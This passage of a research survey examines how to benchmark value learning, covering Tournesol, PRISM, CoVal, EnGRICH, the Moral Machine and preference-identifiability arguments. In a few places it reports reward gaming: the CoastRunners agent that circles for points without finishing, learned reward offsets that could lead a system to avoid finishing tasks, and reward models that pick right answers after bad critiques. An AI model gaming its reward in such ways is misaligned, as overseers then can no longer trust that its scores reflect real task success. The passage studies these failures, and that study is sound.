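Hoang and colleagues tried different quantiles on 484 videos with at least 100 comparisons from at least 10 contributors. The videos whose ranks changed most included political ones and ones on divisive subjects such as eating meat. The choice of 20% is defensible for a public recommender, but it is a value judgement by Tournesol's designers. A benchmark that asked methods to predict the pooled scores would partly test how well they reproduced that choice, a problem that predicting individual comparisons avoids.

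### How well it resists attack

Hoang and colleagues tested Solidago on simulated data with 30 users and 50 videos, repeating each test 100 times. Honest users had similar but not identical tastes, and hostile users scored every video opposite to the honest consensus. They varied the share of honest users from 1% to 100% and measured how well the final scores correlated with the true ones.

With a tight limit on each person's influence, such as Tournesol's 0.1, the correlation stayed positive even when most users were hostile. Tournesol gives up some accuracy for this security, because a tight limit also reduces the influence of users with useful input. When most users were honest, a looser limit gave more accurate scores.

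The simulation made attackers easier to beat by assuming that every user with a trusted email address was honest. It therefore didn't cover a dishonest member of a trusted organisation or a hacker who takes over its email system, although the 2021 paper had warned about hacked domains. The test also pooled scores with a median instead of the 20% quantile that Tournesol uses. It is good evidence that the trust system helps against crowds of fake accounts, but much weaker evidence that it helps against a patient attacker with a few real ones.

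A second simulation modeled users who mostly judge videos they already like. This habit made the scores less accurate, especially when the limit on rescaling was so tight that the software could barely adjust anyone's scale. Real contributors somewhat share this habit, so the problem probably affects Tournesol too.

### How much data there is, and whose

By September 2024, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos. There seem to be no newer published totals, though the project is still running and updated its browser extension on 7 May 2026. The 2024 figures average about 19 comparisons per user. Each comparison involves two videos, so the average video appeared in about 11. Tournesol has far fewer judgements than the YouTube comedy dataset, but it records which account made each one and has some evidence that a real person was behind it.

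The data is more uneven than the averages suggest. The 484 videos in the quantile experiment are just over 1% of the total, and most of the others have too few judges to show much about where people agree. In 2021, a few contributors had provided most of the ratings, and most had provided very few. The limit on influence stops heavy users from dominating Tournesol's scores, but they can still dominate the dataset. If a benchmark drew its test comparisons at random, it would mainly measure how well a method predicts the tastes of a few enthusiasts. Its designers could give each person equal weight or hold out some people's judgements entirely, but either way they would rely on many people who had made only a handful of comparisons.

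The 2021 team also noticed that contributors mostly rated videos they thought especially worth recommending. Choosing between two good videos is a demanding test, but a method could do well on it without learning to recognise harmful ones. A benchmark for recommenders would also need bad videos, which somebody would have to ask contributors to watch.

The contributors also don't represent the public. In 2021 the team thought that young, technology-savvy men were probably over-represented, and in 2024 Hoang and colleagues still suspected large biases. Email verification may add to these biases, since the trusted domains include universities and international organisations, and most people have no address at either. Tournesol could compensate by giving more weight to members of under-represented groups, or by predicting how people who don't take part would have voted. But Hoang and colleagues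 pointed out that attackers would then have a reason to pretend to belong to those groups. Tournesol would have to verify personal details as well as email addresses, which would be harder and would intrude on people's privacy.

A trusted address doesn't prove expertise either. The domain of EPFL, a Swiss technical university, is on the trusted list because creating many accounts there is hard. An EPFL address doesn't show whether its owner is a professor or a first-year student, or whether they know anything about vaccines. In 2021 Tournesol asked contributors for their degrees and areas of expertise, and hoped to give experts more votes on technical subjects. Three years later, certifying and using expertise was still on its list of future work. Hoang and colleagues suggested asking bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for their members' top recommendations, and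 letting institutions and peers vouch for what a person knows.

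## The case for recording disagreement and reasons

Tournesol stores each contributor's comparisons separately and pools them by a published rule. Developers of language models often put everyone's comparisons in one file without recording who made which, then fit a single reward model to all of them. Critics of this practice, often called pluralists, object that a method can do well on a benchmark built from such a file by predicting an average of people who disagree, even if it mispredicts many of their individual judgements. Pluralists want datasets to show who made each judgement and, where possible, why.

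### How merging picks a winner

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the data, such as the judge's identity or the instructions the judge followed. They proved that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such data ranks options by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all its opponents. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often.

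Suppose 55% of people rank A above B above C, and the other 45% rank B above C above A. The last column gives the fitted Bradley–Terry scores, set to add up to zero.

| Option | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0.15 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | 0.68 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | −0.84 |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but the model puts B first because B wins every comparison with C. It predicts that B beats A 63% of the time, but B wins only 45% of their comparisons. Without C in the data, A would come first, so the order of A and B depends on an option that nobody ranks first. This matters for language models because developers choose which responses to compare, and their choice can affect which one wins.

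B could be the right winner, since nobody ranks it last, whereas 45% of people rank A last. Tournesol's 20% quantile would probably favour B for the same reason. But Tournesol's designers chose their rule openly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every way of training on preferences contains some rule for collective decisions, even if the developers didn't mean to choose one.

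Merging also limits what a benchmark can measure. On a test set of merged comparisons from the example, the fitted model would be correct about 67% of the time. Ranking A first would raise this to 70%, and no single ranking can do better. A method that used each judge's group could reach 100%, but it can't learn the groups from a dataset that doesn't identify the judges.

The merged data also leaves out how much each choice matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and asks them whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If most users have high incomes and find the information slightly annoying, a chatbot trained on their votes will learn to leave it out, although it could decide whether a poorer student can afford college. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover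 the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Recording strength of feeling would help, but they warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Borda counting also gives people a reason to lie. In the example, A's supporters could move A into first place by claiming to prefer C to B. A's count would stay at 55%, B's would fall to 45%, and C's would rise only to 50%.

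Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial remedy that works even when nobody recorded the hidden context. Their model learns a range of possible scores for each response, and a wide range suggests that people judged the response by different standards. They tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators had judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. One version of the new model did so 32% of the time when they used its average scores, but only 13% when they used scores from near the bottom of each range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66% either way, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

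This method can detect that people disagree, but not who disagrees with whom.

### PRISM and the people behind the ratings

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant first answered a survey about their background, their values and what they wanted from a chatbot. They then held about six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them, and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four language models, from a pool of 21, answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the best one. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and links every rating to the participant's pseudonymous profile.

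The models' rankings depended on whom the team asked. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, and Mistral's 7B model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this was probably chance, since rankings also varied a lot between random samples of 100 people. But preferences differed even among seven religious and seven irreligious participants who had all asked some version of "Does God exist?"

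In the US sample, the most popular model's answer had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite of the four on the screen. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, so participants shared some tastes, but more than half would still have preferred a different answer.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. When the group was 100 white Americans, the population did better on average than when it was a representative sample of 100 people, but non-white participants did worse. A benchmark that reported only the average would rank the first arrangement higher without showing that non-white participants were worse off under it.

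PRISM also lets researchers compare what people say they want with what they choose. The qualities participants called important in the survey were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing a model. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the task design may have contributed to this gap. If the gap is real, a dataset that contains only stated values or only choices will give an incomplete record of people's preferences.

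PRISM's sample still leans white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English. Only the British and American parts were designed to match census data. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so hardly any two people judged the same set of answers. PRISM can therefore show how one person's ratings differ from another's, but not directly how opinion divides over a particular answer.

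### Answers different enough to disagree about

Identifying the judges doesn't help much if all the answers they see are alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers only secular replies, the dataset won't record this difference.

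They tested how common the problem is with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, recruited by the polling company YouGov to be nationally representative. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had selected three answers to express contrasting values, such as religious tradition, secular reasoning and a balance of the two. The fourth was a language model's normal answer. Preferences centred on the balanced answers, but every country had many people on each side. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, whose English answers nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of the participants' preferences fell within the range the models covered.

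Developers usually build preference datasets by having a model answer the same prompt several times. When Zhang and colleagues collected four answers per prompt this way, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer where one was possible. The figure rose to 60% when they asked the models to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", so the models could express traditional values but rarely did so by default.

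The team also tested whether a model could learn such values from PRISM's prompts. Models trained on PRISM's original answers expressed the chosen value more strongly than the untrained versions only about half the time, no better than chance. Models trained on the more varied answers did so in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. This is good evidence that similar answers prevent learning. But because GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, the experiment doesn't show how well a method would learn from real people.

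Zhang and colleagues used the varied answers to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The team trained the annotators, tested their attention and had people check their written explanations. The full set of annotators doesn't match the population of the five countries, but the team provides subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, with 2,215 people in total.

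Two features make this dataset more useful than PRISM for comparing value-learning methods. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can test whether a method predicts how opinion divides. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM, so researchers can give a method some of a person's comparisons and test whether it predicts the rest. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons.

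### CoVal and the reasons for a ranking

Free-text explanations are hard to score, so *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI project, collected reasons as rubrics, or lists of criteria. About 1,000 people from 19 countries each saw up to 20 prompts on subjects where values matter. They ranked four answers to each prompt, then rated six criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 (something to avoid) to 10 (something to do). They could also write and rate their own criteria. After the team removed unclear and irrelevant criteria, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained.

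The criteria can show conflicts that a ranking doesn't. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny, in which a man has several wives, in rural Senegal. The criteria with positive average ratings included avoiding religious commentary unless the user asks for it, but also explaining the Islamic context.

Hitzig and colleagues score an answer by adding up the weights of the criteria it meets. A criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated 6 on average has a weight of 12, while one that only its author rated, also at 6, has a weight of 6. So sixteen people have only twice the influence of one, which protects unusual views but also gives a careless criterion a lot of weight. The researchers then divide the total by the highest achievable score. They also made a shorter version, which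 keeps at most four popular and compatible criteria per prompt and counts how many the answer meets.

The test of the rubrics used 140 of the prompts. For each prompt, judges ranked the crowd's original favorite answer and two new rewrites of it. Of the 982 judges, 685 were from the original study and 297 were new. When two answers had different scores, judges preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores agreed with the crowd's average ranking on about 75% of pairs. This figure is higher partly because averaging removes much of the variation between individuals. The short rubrics did about as well as the full ones, and both worked for the new judges too.

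The reasons people give for one set of answers help predict their rankings of a partly new set. But the team had a model write one of the two rewrites to satisfy the rubric, so the test partly measured whether people liked answers written to their own criteria. The team also compared the rubric scores with chance, not with a reward model trained on the original rankings. The result doesn't show that recording reasons gives better predictions than recording more choices would.

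The clearer advantage is that people can inspect a rubric and dispute its criteria, whereas an ordinary reward model gives them only a final number. On a prompt from a parent who wanted to talk to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay, one version of GPT-5 lost points because it didn't encourage the parent to express unconditional love. Someone who thinks a chatbot shouldn't push this can remove the criterion and see whether the models' ranking changes.

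### Describing one person's values

CoVal's criteria apply to one prompt at a time. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tried to describe what a person values across many questions. A language model read some of the person's ratings and wrote a short profile of the values that might explain them. Another model, trained on other people's data, then used the profile to predict the person's remaining ratings.

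On whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine, for example, the predicting model gave a 92% probability of "moral" for a profile that stressed individual liberty and a 94% probability of "immoral" for one that put the collective good first.

The team measured how much each kind of information about a person reduced the error in predicting their ratings. The person's own earlier ratings helped most. The profiles kept more than 70% of that benefit on all four large datasets. They also predicted ratings better than demographic details such as age and ethnicity on every dataset that had such details, except a survey of American political opinion, where party affiliation was very informative. In one of the four large datasets, the raters were abstract values, rights and duties rather than people. Results on PRISM's chatbot preferences were much noisier because the team had only about 8,000 of them.

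If a benchmark rewards only accuracy, methods should use the earlier ratings directly and skip the profile. The advantage of a profile is that the person can read and correct it. They may need to, because different sets of values can fit the same ratings and the language model may guess one. Some people may also not want software to infer their values at all.

The profiles also helped to show what people disagreed about. The team sorted people who had rated chatbot conversations for toxicity into two groups, each with one shared profile, and this kept 60% of the useful information. The groups differed mainly in how much offensive language they tolerated. Grouping worked less well for a hate speech dataset, so a benchmark that replaced individuals with a few typical judges would lose more information there.

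### The right choice for a bad reason

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a different argument for recording reasons that applies even if everyone agrees. Some reward models write a critique of two answers before choosing between them. Because there are only two options, the model can easily choose correctly after a bad critique, and ordinary training then rewards both the critique and the choice.

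The EnGRICH team used 60,000 pairs of answers. For 12,000 of them they had critiques written by people, and for the rest only the preferred answer. They trained a helper model on the human critiques to list the points that a good critique should cover, and to check whether the reward model had covered each one correctly, missed it or got it wrong. A critique with m correct points, u missing ones and e wrong ones scores

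2m/(2m + u + 2e)

Three correct points, one missing and one wrong give a score of 6/9, or about 0.67. The reward model received this score as a bonus only when it also chose the right answer. The helper could write such lists for any pair, so the 12,000 human critiques also improved training on the other 48,000 pairs.

Across seven benchmarks, including the creative-writing benchmark LitBench, a small Qwen model trained this way averaged 69.2%, compared with 65.9% when the team rewarded only its format and correct choices. For a larger Gemma model, the averages were 70.3% and 67.4%. When the team removed the bonus from the Gemma model's training, the share of its correct choices that came with a critique GPT-5.5 judged unreliable rose from 17% to 26%. In a separate test, the team kept all 60,000 preference labels and varied only the number of human critiques. Results improved with more critiques.

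EnGRICH provides stronger evidence than CoVal for recording reasons, because it compares training with and without them. But it treats one answer in each pair as correct, so it provides no evidence for recording disagreement. It also suggests that held-out accuracy can overrate a method, since a reward model gets full credit for a correct choice whatever it wrote beforehand.

### Scoring without merging

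A practical objection to recording disagreement and reasons is that a benchmark needs one score, or researchers can't agree on which method did better. If a dataset has hundreds of conflicting judges and thousands of criteria, almost any method will do best on some measure.

Pluralists answer that a benchmark can keep the judgements separate and still produce a score. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that did this, with predictions from 15 teams. Teams could predict the spread of people's answers to each item, each individual's answer, or both.

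In one item, Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi". Four people rated the reply's sarcasm from 1 to 6, giving it 1, 3, 1 and 2. If a method predicts that everyone will answer 1, a quarter of its prediction would have to move up one step and another quarter two steps to match the real spread, so its error is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 steps. A method that predicts half 1s, a quarter 2s and a quarter 3s has no error by this measure, even if it can't predict who answered 3. Scoring its prediction for each person would reveal that failure.

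Predicting individual annotators' answers is closely related to predicting the spread of answers across annotators. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) showed that a language model could predict individual annotators' answers from examples of their earlier ones, and that adding up these predictions gave a competitive estimate of the spread. The competition covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one statement follows from another, so it didn't test value learning. But the same scoring would work on the Community Alignment prompts that at least ten people judged.

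Scoring the spread of answers also reveals a fault that scoring against a single correct answer would hide. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) compared models' answers to survey questions with those of real people, before and after developers trained the models to follow instructions or human preferences. In nearly every case, the trained version's answers were further from the human spread. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the distance from Japanese respondents' answers rose from 0.40 to 0.55, where 0 is a perfect match.

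Averaging a method's errors over many people can hide a badly served minority, as PRISM's averages did. Sorensen's dissertation, which develops a framework from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), therefore proposes benchmarks that score a method separately for each person and then combine the scores by a stated rule. The rules range from taking a plain average to using only the worst score.

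Suppose one value-learning method predicts three people's judgements with 90%, 90% and 54% accuracy, and another gets 75% for each of them. The first method has the higher average (78% against 75%), but the second has the better worst result (75% against 54%). Readers can choose between these measures if a benchmark reports all six figures, but not if it reports only the averages.

This meets the demand for one score, but it has drawbacks. Estimating each person's preferences takes a lot of data. If a benchmark reports many scores without combining them, many methods may tie for first, each better than the others at something. Sorensen also points out that many philosophers who believe in several distinct values deny that anyone can trade them off against each other. On their view, no rule for combining the scores would be right.

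## The case that matching judgements is not learning values

Even a dataset that identifies every judge and records their reasons still measures how well a method predicts judgements. Some sceptics argue that no number of judgements can reveal the values behind them. Others argue that preferences are the wrong thing to learn, or that ethics has no right answers to test a method against.

### The same choices from different values

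Suppose Ana compares videos by adding a score for accuracy to a score for how confident the presenter sounds, and always picks the one with the higher total. Video a has 6 points for accuracy and 3 for confidence, video b has 8 and 0, and video c has 2 and 1, so she ranks them a, b, c. Three value-learning methods could all predict this ranking based on different assumptions about her.

| What the method assumes about Ana | Ranking it predicts | Video it would recommend |
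|---|---|---|
| She values accuracy and confidence, and judges both correctly | a, b, c | a |
| She values only accuracy, but mistakes confidence for accuracy | a, b, c | b |
| She wants as little of either as possible, and always chooses the opposite of what she wants | a, b, c | c |

The methods tie on held-out accuracy because they make the same prediction for every pair, but they imply different recommendations. Suppose a new video scores 1 for accuracy and 9 for confidence. All three methods correctly predict that Ana will prefer it to the others. It is the best video to recommend if she values confidence, but the worst if confidence only misleads her.

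In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function, which scores what the person might do, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. They assume the learner can already predict what the person would do in every situation, which on a benchmark would mean perfect accuracy. Any reward function still fits, because some planner will turn it into that behaviour.

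Machine-learning researchers usually choose the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. If a planner and reward function fit the behaviour, running the planner on the reward function reproduces it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the behaviour. For example, the person might value nothing and follow a fixed script, or might value doing exactly what they do at each moment. Reversing both the values and the planner, as in the last row of the table, adds little more than two minus signs to the program.

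A realistic explanation needs much more detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic planner would have to account for the size of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the true explanation is probably more complex than the absurd ones, but they call this a conjecture. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give any explanation a short program. Even without the conjecture, simplicity hardly distinguishes a person's values from their exact opposite.

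The Bradley–Terry model has the same ambiguity. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses a more general model of choice with a parameter, β, for how reliably people choose what they value. For two options, it is the Bradley–Terry model with the difference between the scores multiplied by β. Changing the sign of β and of both scores leaves the probability the same. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model sets β to 1, so it assumes that people tend to choose what they value and that their mistakes are random. This sensibly rules out the possibility that Ana always chooses what she doesn't want, but it also rules out, without evidence, the possibility that confident presenters mislead her.

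### Adding assumptions about error

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that value learning is hopeless. People constantly infer what others want, and often agree, so they must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. A value-learning method needs similar assumptions about which values are likely and what counts as a mistake. If Ana switches to video b after someone checks the facts for her, most people would conclude that she cared about accuracy all along. This assumes that her informed choice is closer to her values than her first one, a reasonable assumption that isn't in the data.

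Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a more systematic assumption, called resource rationality, that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. Under this assumption, many biases look like sensible shortcuts. For example, trusting a confident presenter can be sensible because checking a video's accuracy can take hours and confident presenters often do know the subject. A method that made this assumption would give more weight to choices people had thought about for longer.

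This would exclude the Ana who always acts against her own wishes. It wouldn't settle whether she enjoys confidence or is misled by it, although records of how long she took might help. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version of this idea and thought it would be extremely difficult to apply. They also objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. That objection applies to theories that explain biases by what helped our ancestors, but a method can assume that people save effort without assuming anything about evolution.

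Researchers can also study how much a wrong assumption matters. For methods that infer a reward function from behaviour, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives exact conditions for how far people can depart from each standard model of behaviour before the inferred values become wrong. Checking those conditions still requires knowing something about how people actually depart from the model.

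Another option is to act cautiously when several explanations fit. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing the option whose lowest value, across all the reward functions that fit the evidence, is highest. If Ana may or may not value confidence, video a is worth 9 or 6 to her and video b is worth 8 either way, so a simple version of this rule recommends b. But if the recommender also allows for the possibility that Ana wants the opposite of what she chooses, videos a, b and c might be worth −9, −8 and −3. The same rule then recommends c, so even a cautious system has to decide which explanations to take seriously.

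A benchmark's held-out accuracy can therefore show which method best predicts Ana's choices, but not which method makes the right assumption about her mistakes. Researchers should state the assumption their method makes, and the dataset should include evidence about it, such as second verdicts after a fact check.

### Preferences as the wrong target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would object even to a method that recovered everyone's preferences perfectly. They criticise assumptions they call preferentist: that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that an aligned AI system should satisfy one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many.

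In their view, a preference contains too little information to represent a value. It records that one option is better than another, but not why. Values such as honesty, health and beauty describe what is good about something, and people construct their preferences from such values as they need them. A method that learns only the preferences may therefore extend them to new cases in ways people would reject. For example, judging whether research is novel requires comparing it with what is already known. A paper that was novel in 2020 wouldn't be novel if it were resubmitted unchanged today, so no score based on the text alone could be right in both cases.

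Tournesol's optional criteria, such as reliability and clarity, partly meet this objection, and so do CoVal's rubrics.

Some options may also be impossible to rank. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who can stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may think neither option is better, but also not think they are equal. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary abroad should make the person prefer to move, but it may not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people had such gaps in their preferences.

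The Bradley–Terry model can't represent these gaps because it gives each option a single score, so either one option scores higher or the two tie. A Tournesol contributor who can't compare a mathematics lecture with a film about grief may leave the slider in the middle, and the software will treat the videos as equally good. Other models can give each option a range of scores. If staying scores from 3 to 8 and moving scores from 4 to 7, the ranges overlap and the model doesn't have to rank one above the other. A benchmark could test such models by letting people answer "I can't compare these" and checking how well the models predict that answer.

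Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and want the people affected to negotiate these standards. Datasets would then need different questions, but developers would still need to collect judgements to find out which standards people accept. Tournesol's main question is already partly about a recommender's role, since it concerns what the site should recommend rather than what the contributor would like to watch.

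They also accept learning a reward function for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Ranking videos by clarity is probably such a task, but ranking them by everything that matters probably isn't. Their argument therefore limits what a preference benchmark can cover without making it useless.

### The Moral Machine as a moral standard

*Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2025) argues that nobody can build a benchmark for whether an AI system is ethical. A benchmark needs right answers. Image datasets contain wrong labels, but there is still a fact about whether a photograph shows a cat. Anyone who benchmarks ethics in the same way assumes that moral facts exist and that we can know them. Some philosophers dispute this because they think moral claims express attitudes and are neither true nor false,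 and others because they think all moral claims are false.

Their main example is the Moral Machine, a website about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. Visitors see 13 scenarios per session and choose which of two groups the car should spare. The groups differ in nine ways, including age, sex, fitness, social status and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. People tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old.

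In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues used about 18 million of these comparisons, from 1.3 million people, to build a system that makes such choices. They fitted a model of each person's preferences, averaged the models, and used the average to make the choices. They meant the system only for dilemmas that the car had no technical way to avoid and that the law didn't settle.

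Noothigattu and colleagues found that, on Moral Machine data, the average model agreed with a vote among the individual models on 98.2% of two-way choices. This shows that averaging loses little information, but not that the models represent real people well. They could test how well the models matched voters only by simulating voters whose preferences they had chosen themselves. Individual models learned from 30 comparisons per voter picked the right winner among five options 84.3% of the time, rising to 92.4% with 100 comparisons. Real Moral Machine users had made about 14 comparisons each.

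LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objected that "survey data is being used as a proxy for moral facts". Philosophers invented trolley problems, in which someone must choose who dies, to bring out conflicts between intuitions and between theories. The dilemmas have no right answer by design, so they make a poor benchmark. LaCroix reports that the project was originally meant to be purely descriptive, and that some of its researchers proposed automating decisions a month after they published the survey, but the first version of the voting paper came out about a year before the survey results. Awad and colleagues' manuscript also had the phrase "Path to Universal Machine Ethics" in its subtitle, so at least some of the team had larger ambitions early on.

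Later researchers have used the data to grade language models. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested 19 models in 107 languages and found that most didn't match human preferences well. They call the human responses "the ground truth for alignment", but add that the responses don't prescribe how a system should act.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) compared 75 model configurations with average human responses on all nine factors. A tenfold increase in a model's size reduced its distance from those averages by about 21%. Takemoto describes this as an improvement in "moral judgment capabilities", but acknowledges that the averages mostly reflect Western participants and aren't a universal moral standard.

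A higher score for matching respondents' judgements doesn't show that a model is more ethical. Suppose respondents are 30 percentage points more likely to spare an executive than a homeless person. A model that ignored social status would score worse than one that shared the respondents' bias, although many people would call the impartial model more ethical. LaCroix and Luccioni also worry about commercial misuse. A carmaker could cite a higher score to advertise its car as more ethical than a competitor's.

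The Moral Machine team warned against treating its own survey as policy, writing in the Behavioral Scientist article *Your (Future) Car's Moral Compass* that people's reported preferences don't necessarily make for wise or just policy.

### Naming whose judgements a method predicts

Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by claiming less. The Moral Machine can be a fair test of how well methods predict its visitors' choices, and *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) used it this way. Its model treats each dilemma as a trade-off between a few moral considerations, and the weights each person gives them as a variation on those of their group. The paper reports that sharing information between people in this way predicted choices more accurately. That result is about learning from few comparisons per person, and it holds whether or not the choices were morally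 right.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses the data to study collective decisions, treating 137 countries as voters. It fits a Bradley–Terry model to each country's choices and excludes countries that have fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios or whose model gets less than half of its training comparisons right. Guessing would get about half right, so some of the remaining models could represent their countries badly. They may be good enough to demonstrate a voting method, but a claim about what a particular country values would need a stricter check.

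A food charity in Pittsburgh had a better reason to use its participants' judgements. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a related project in which a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees compared ways of distributing donated food. Many answered up to 100 questions, and models of their preferences predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. The charity could justify counting these people's views because they had a stake in the decisions and knew the subject, not because the models were accurate.

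LaCroix and Luccioni reject the argument that ethics benchmarks don't need moral facts because a computer can learn to recognise pictures of unicorns even though unicorns don't exist. They answer that people agree about what counts as a unicorn and the pictures are real, whereas data about morality without moral facts could at best be data about preferences or conventions. But they accept that researchers could perhaps benchmark conventions, and they recommend asking which values a system follows, and whose. All of this is compatible with a value-learning benchmark, because the benchmark only needs facts about what certain people judged, and its dataset records them.

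They also argue that benchmarking ethics would be impossible even if moral facts existed, because no dataset can cover every rare situation a system might meet. This is a good reason not to certify a system as ethical because of a test score. It is a weaker objection to using benchmarks to compare methods, since image benchmarks also miss rare cases and have still ranked methods fairly reliably.

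LaCroix and Luccioni want researchers to talk about values instead of ethics. This narrower claim still doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because Ana's values are no easier to infer from her choices than moral facts are. A benchmark of recorded judgements directly measures how well a method predicts judgements. To call this value learning, researchers have to defend an assumption about how those judgements relate to people's values.

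### Tests with a hidden goal

Testers can create a right answer by choosing the goal themselves and hiding it from the learner. Solidago's simulations do this with artificial users, and the Deep Value Benchmark does it by building a known value into the choices a model learns from.

A proposal on an online forum would test a learner using recordings of real people playing a video game. The players are new to the game, try to get the highest score, and make plenty of mistakes. The learner sees what the players saw and did, but never the score. It then plays the game, and the testers grade it on the hidden score. Copying the players would give a poor result, so the learner has to work out what they were trying to do. In a harder version, the learner doesn't see the recordings. It controls a second player with a different view of the game and has to help an imitation of a human player.

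Others in the discussion pointed out that similar material already existed, including two datasets of people playing Atari games. The proposer replied that researchers hadn't agreed on standard rules for using it. Another participant didn't expect advanced AI to have trouble learning human values, so they didn't consider such a benchmark a priority. The proposer answered that a system might know what people value without having that knowledge in a form it could use as a goal.

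A hidden score can reveal errors that held-out accuracy can't. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studied a method that infers the reward for each step from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. One version assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Even after researchers had trained people to choose this way, this version often failed to learn a reward function that led to near-optimal behaviour. The paper links part of the problem to learned rewards that differ from the true ones by a constant.

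As with Bradley–Terry scores, adding a constant to the reward for each step doesn't change the predicted choices if all the clips are equally long. But a system that acts on the new rewards may behave differently. If the constant is 1 point, the system earns an extra point for every step it keeps playing, so it may avoid finishing the task. When the researchers added artificial comparisons that helped determine the constant, the method learned near-optimal behaviour more often.

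A known goal also lets researchers test assumptions about human error. If a method recovers the hidden score better when it assumes that novices plan only a few moves ahead, that is evidence for the assumption. The assumption may not hold in other settings, because novices lose games by reacting slowly or planning badly, while people misjudge videos because they trust a confident presenter or want their own side to be right. Some players will also ignore the score and explore, so the researchers will be wrong about those players' goal.

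The larger drawback is that a game score is much simpler than human values. It is a single number with fixed rules, and it makes every outcome comparable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that human values often lack these properties, so a method could do well on the game because the game left out the difficult part. A game's score can also differ from what its designers wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann mention CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an AI system got a high score by crashing around in circles without finishing the course. A benchmark that used this score as the true goal would count that as success.

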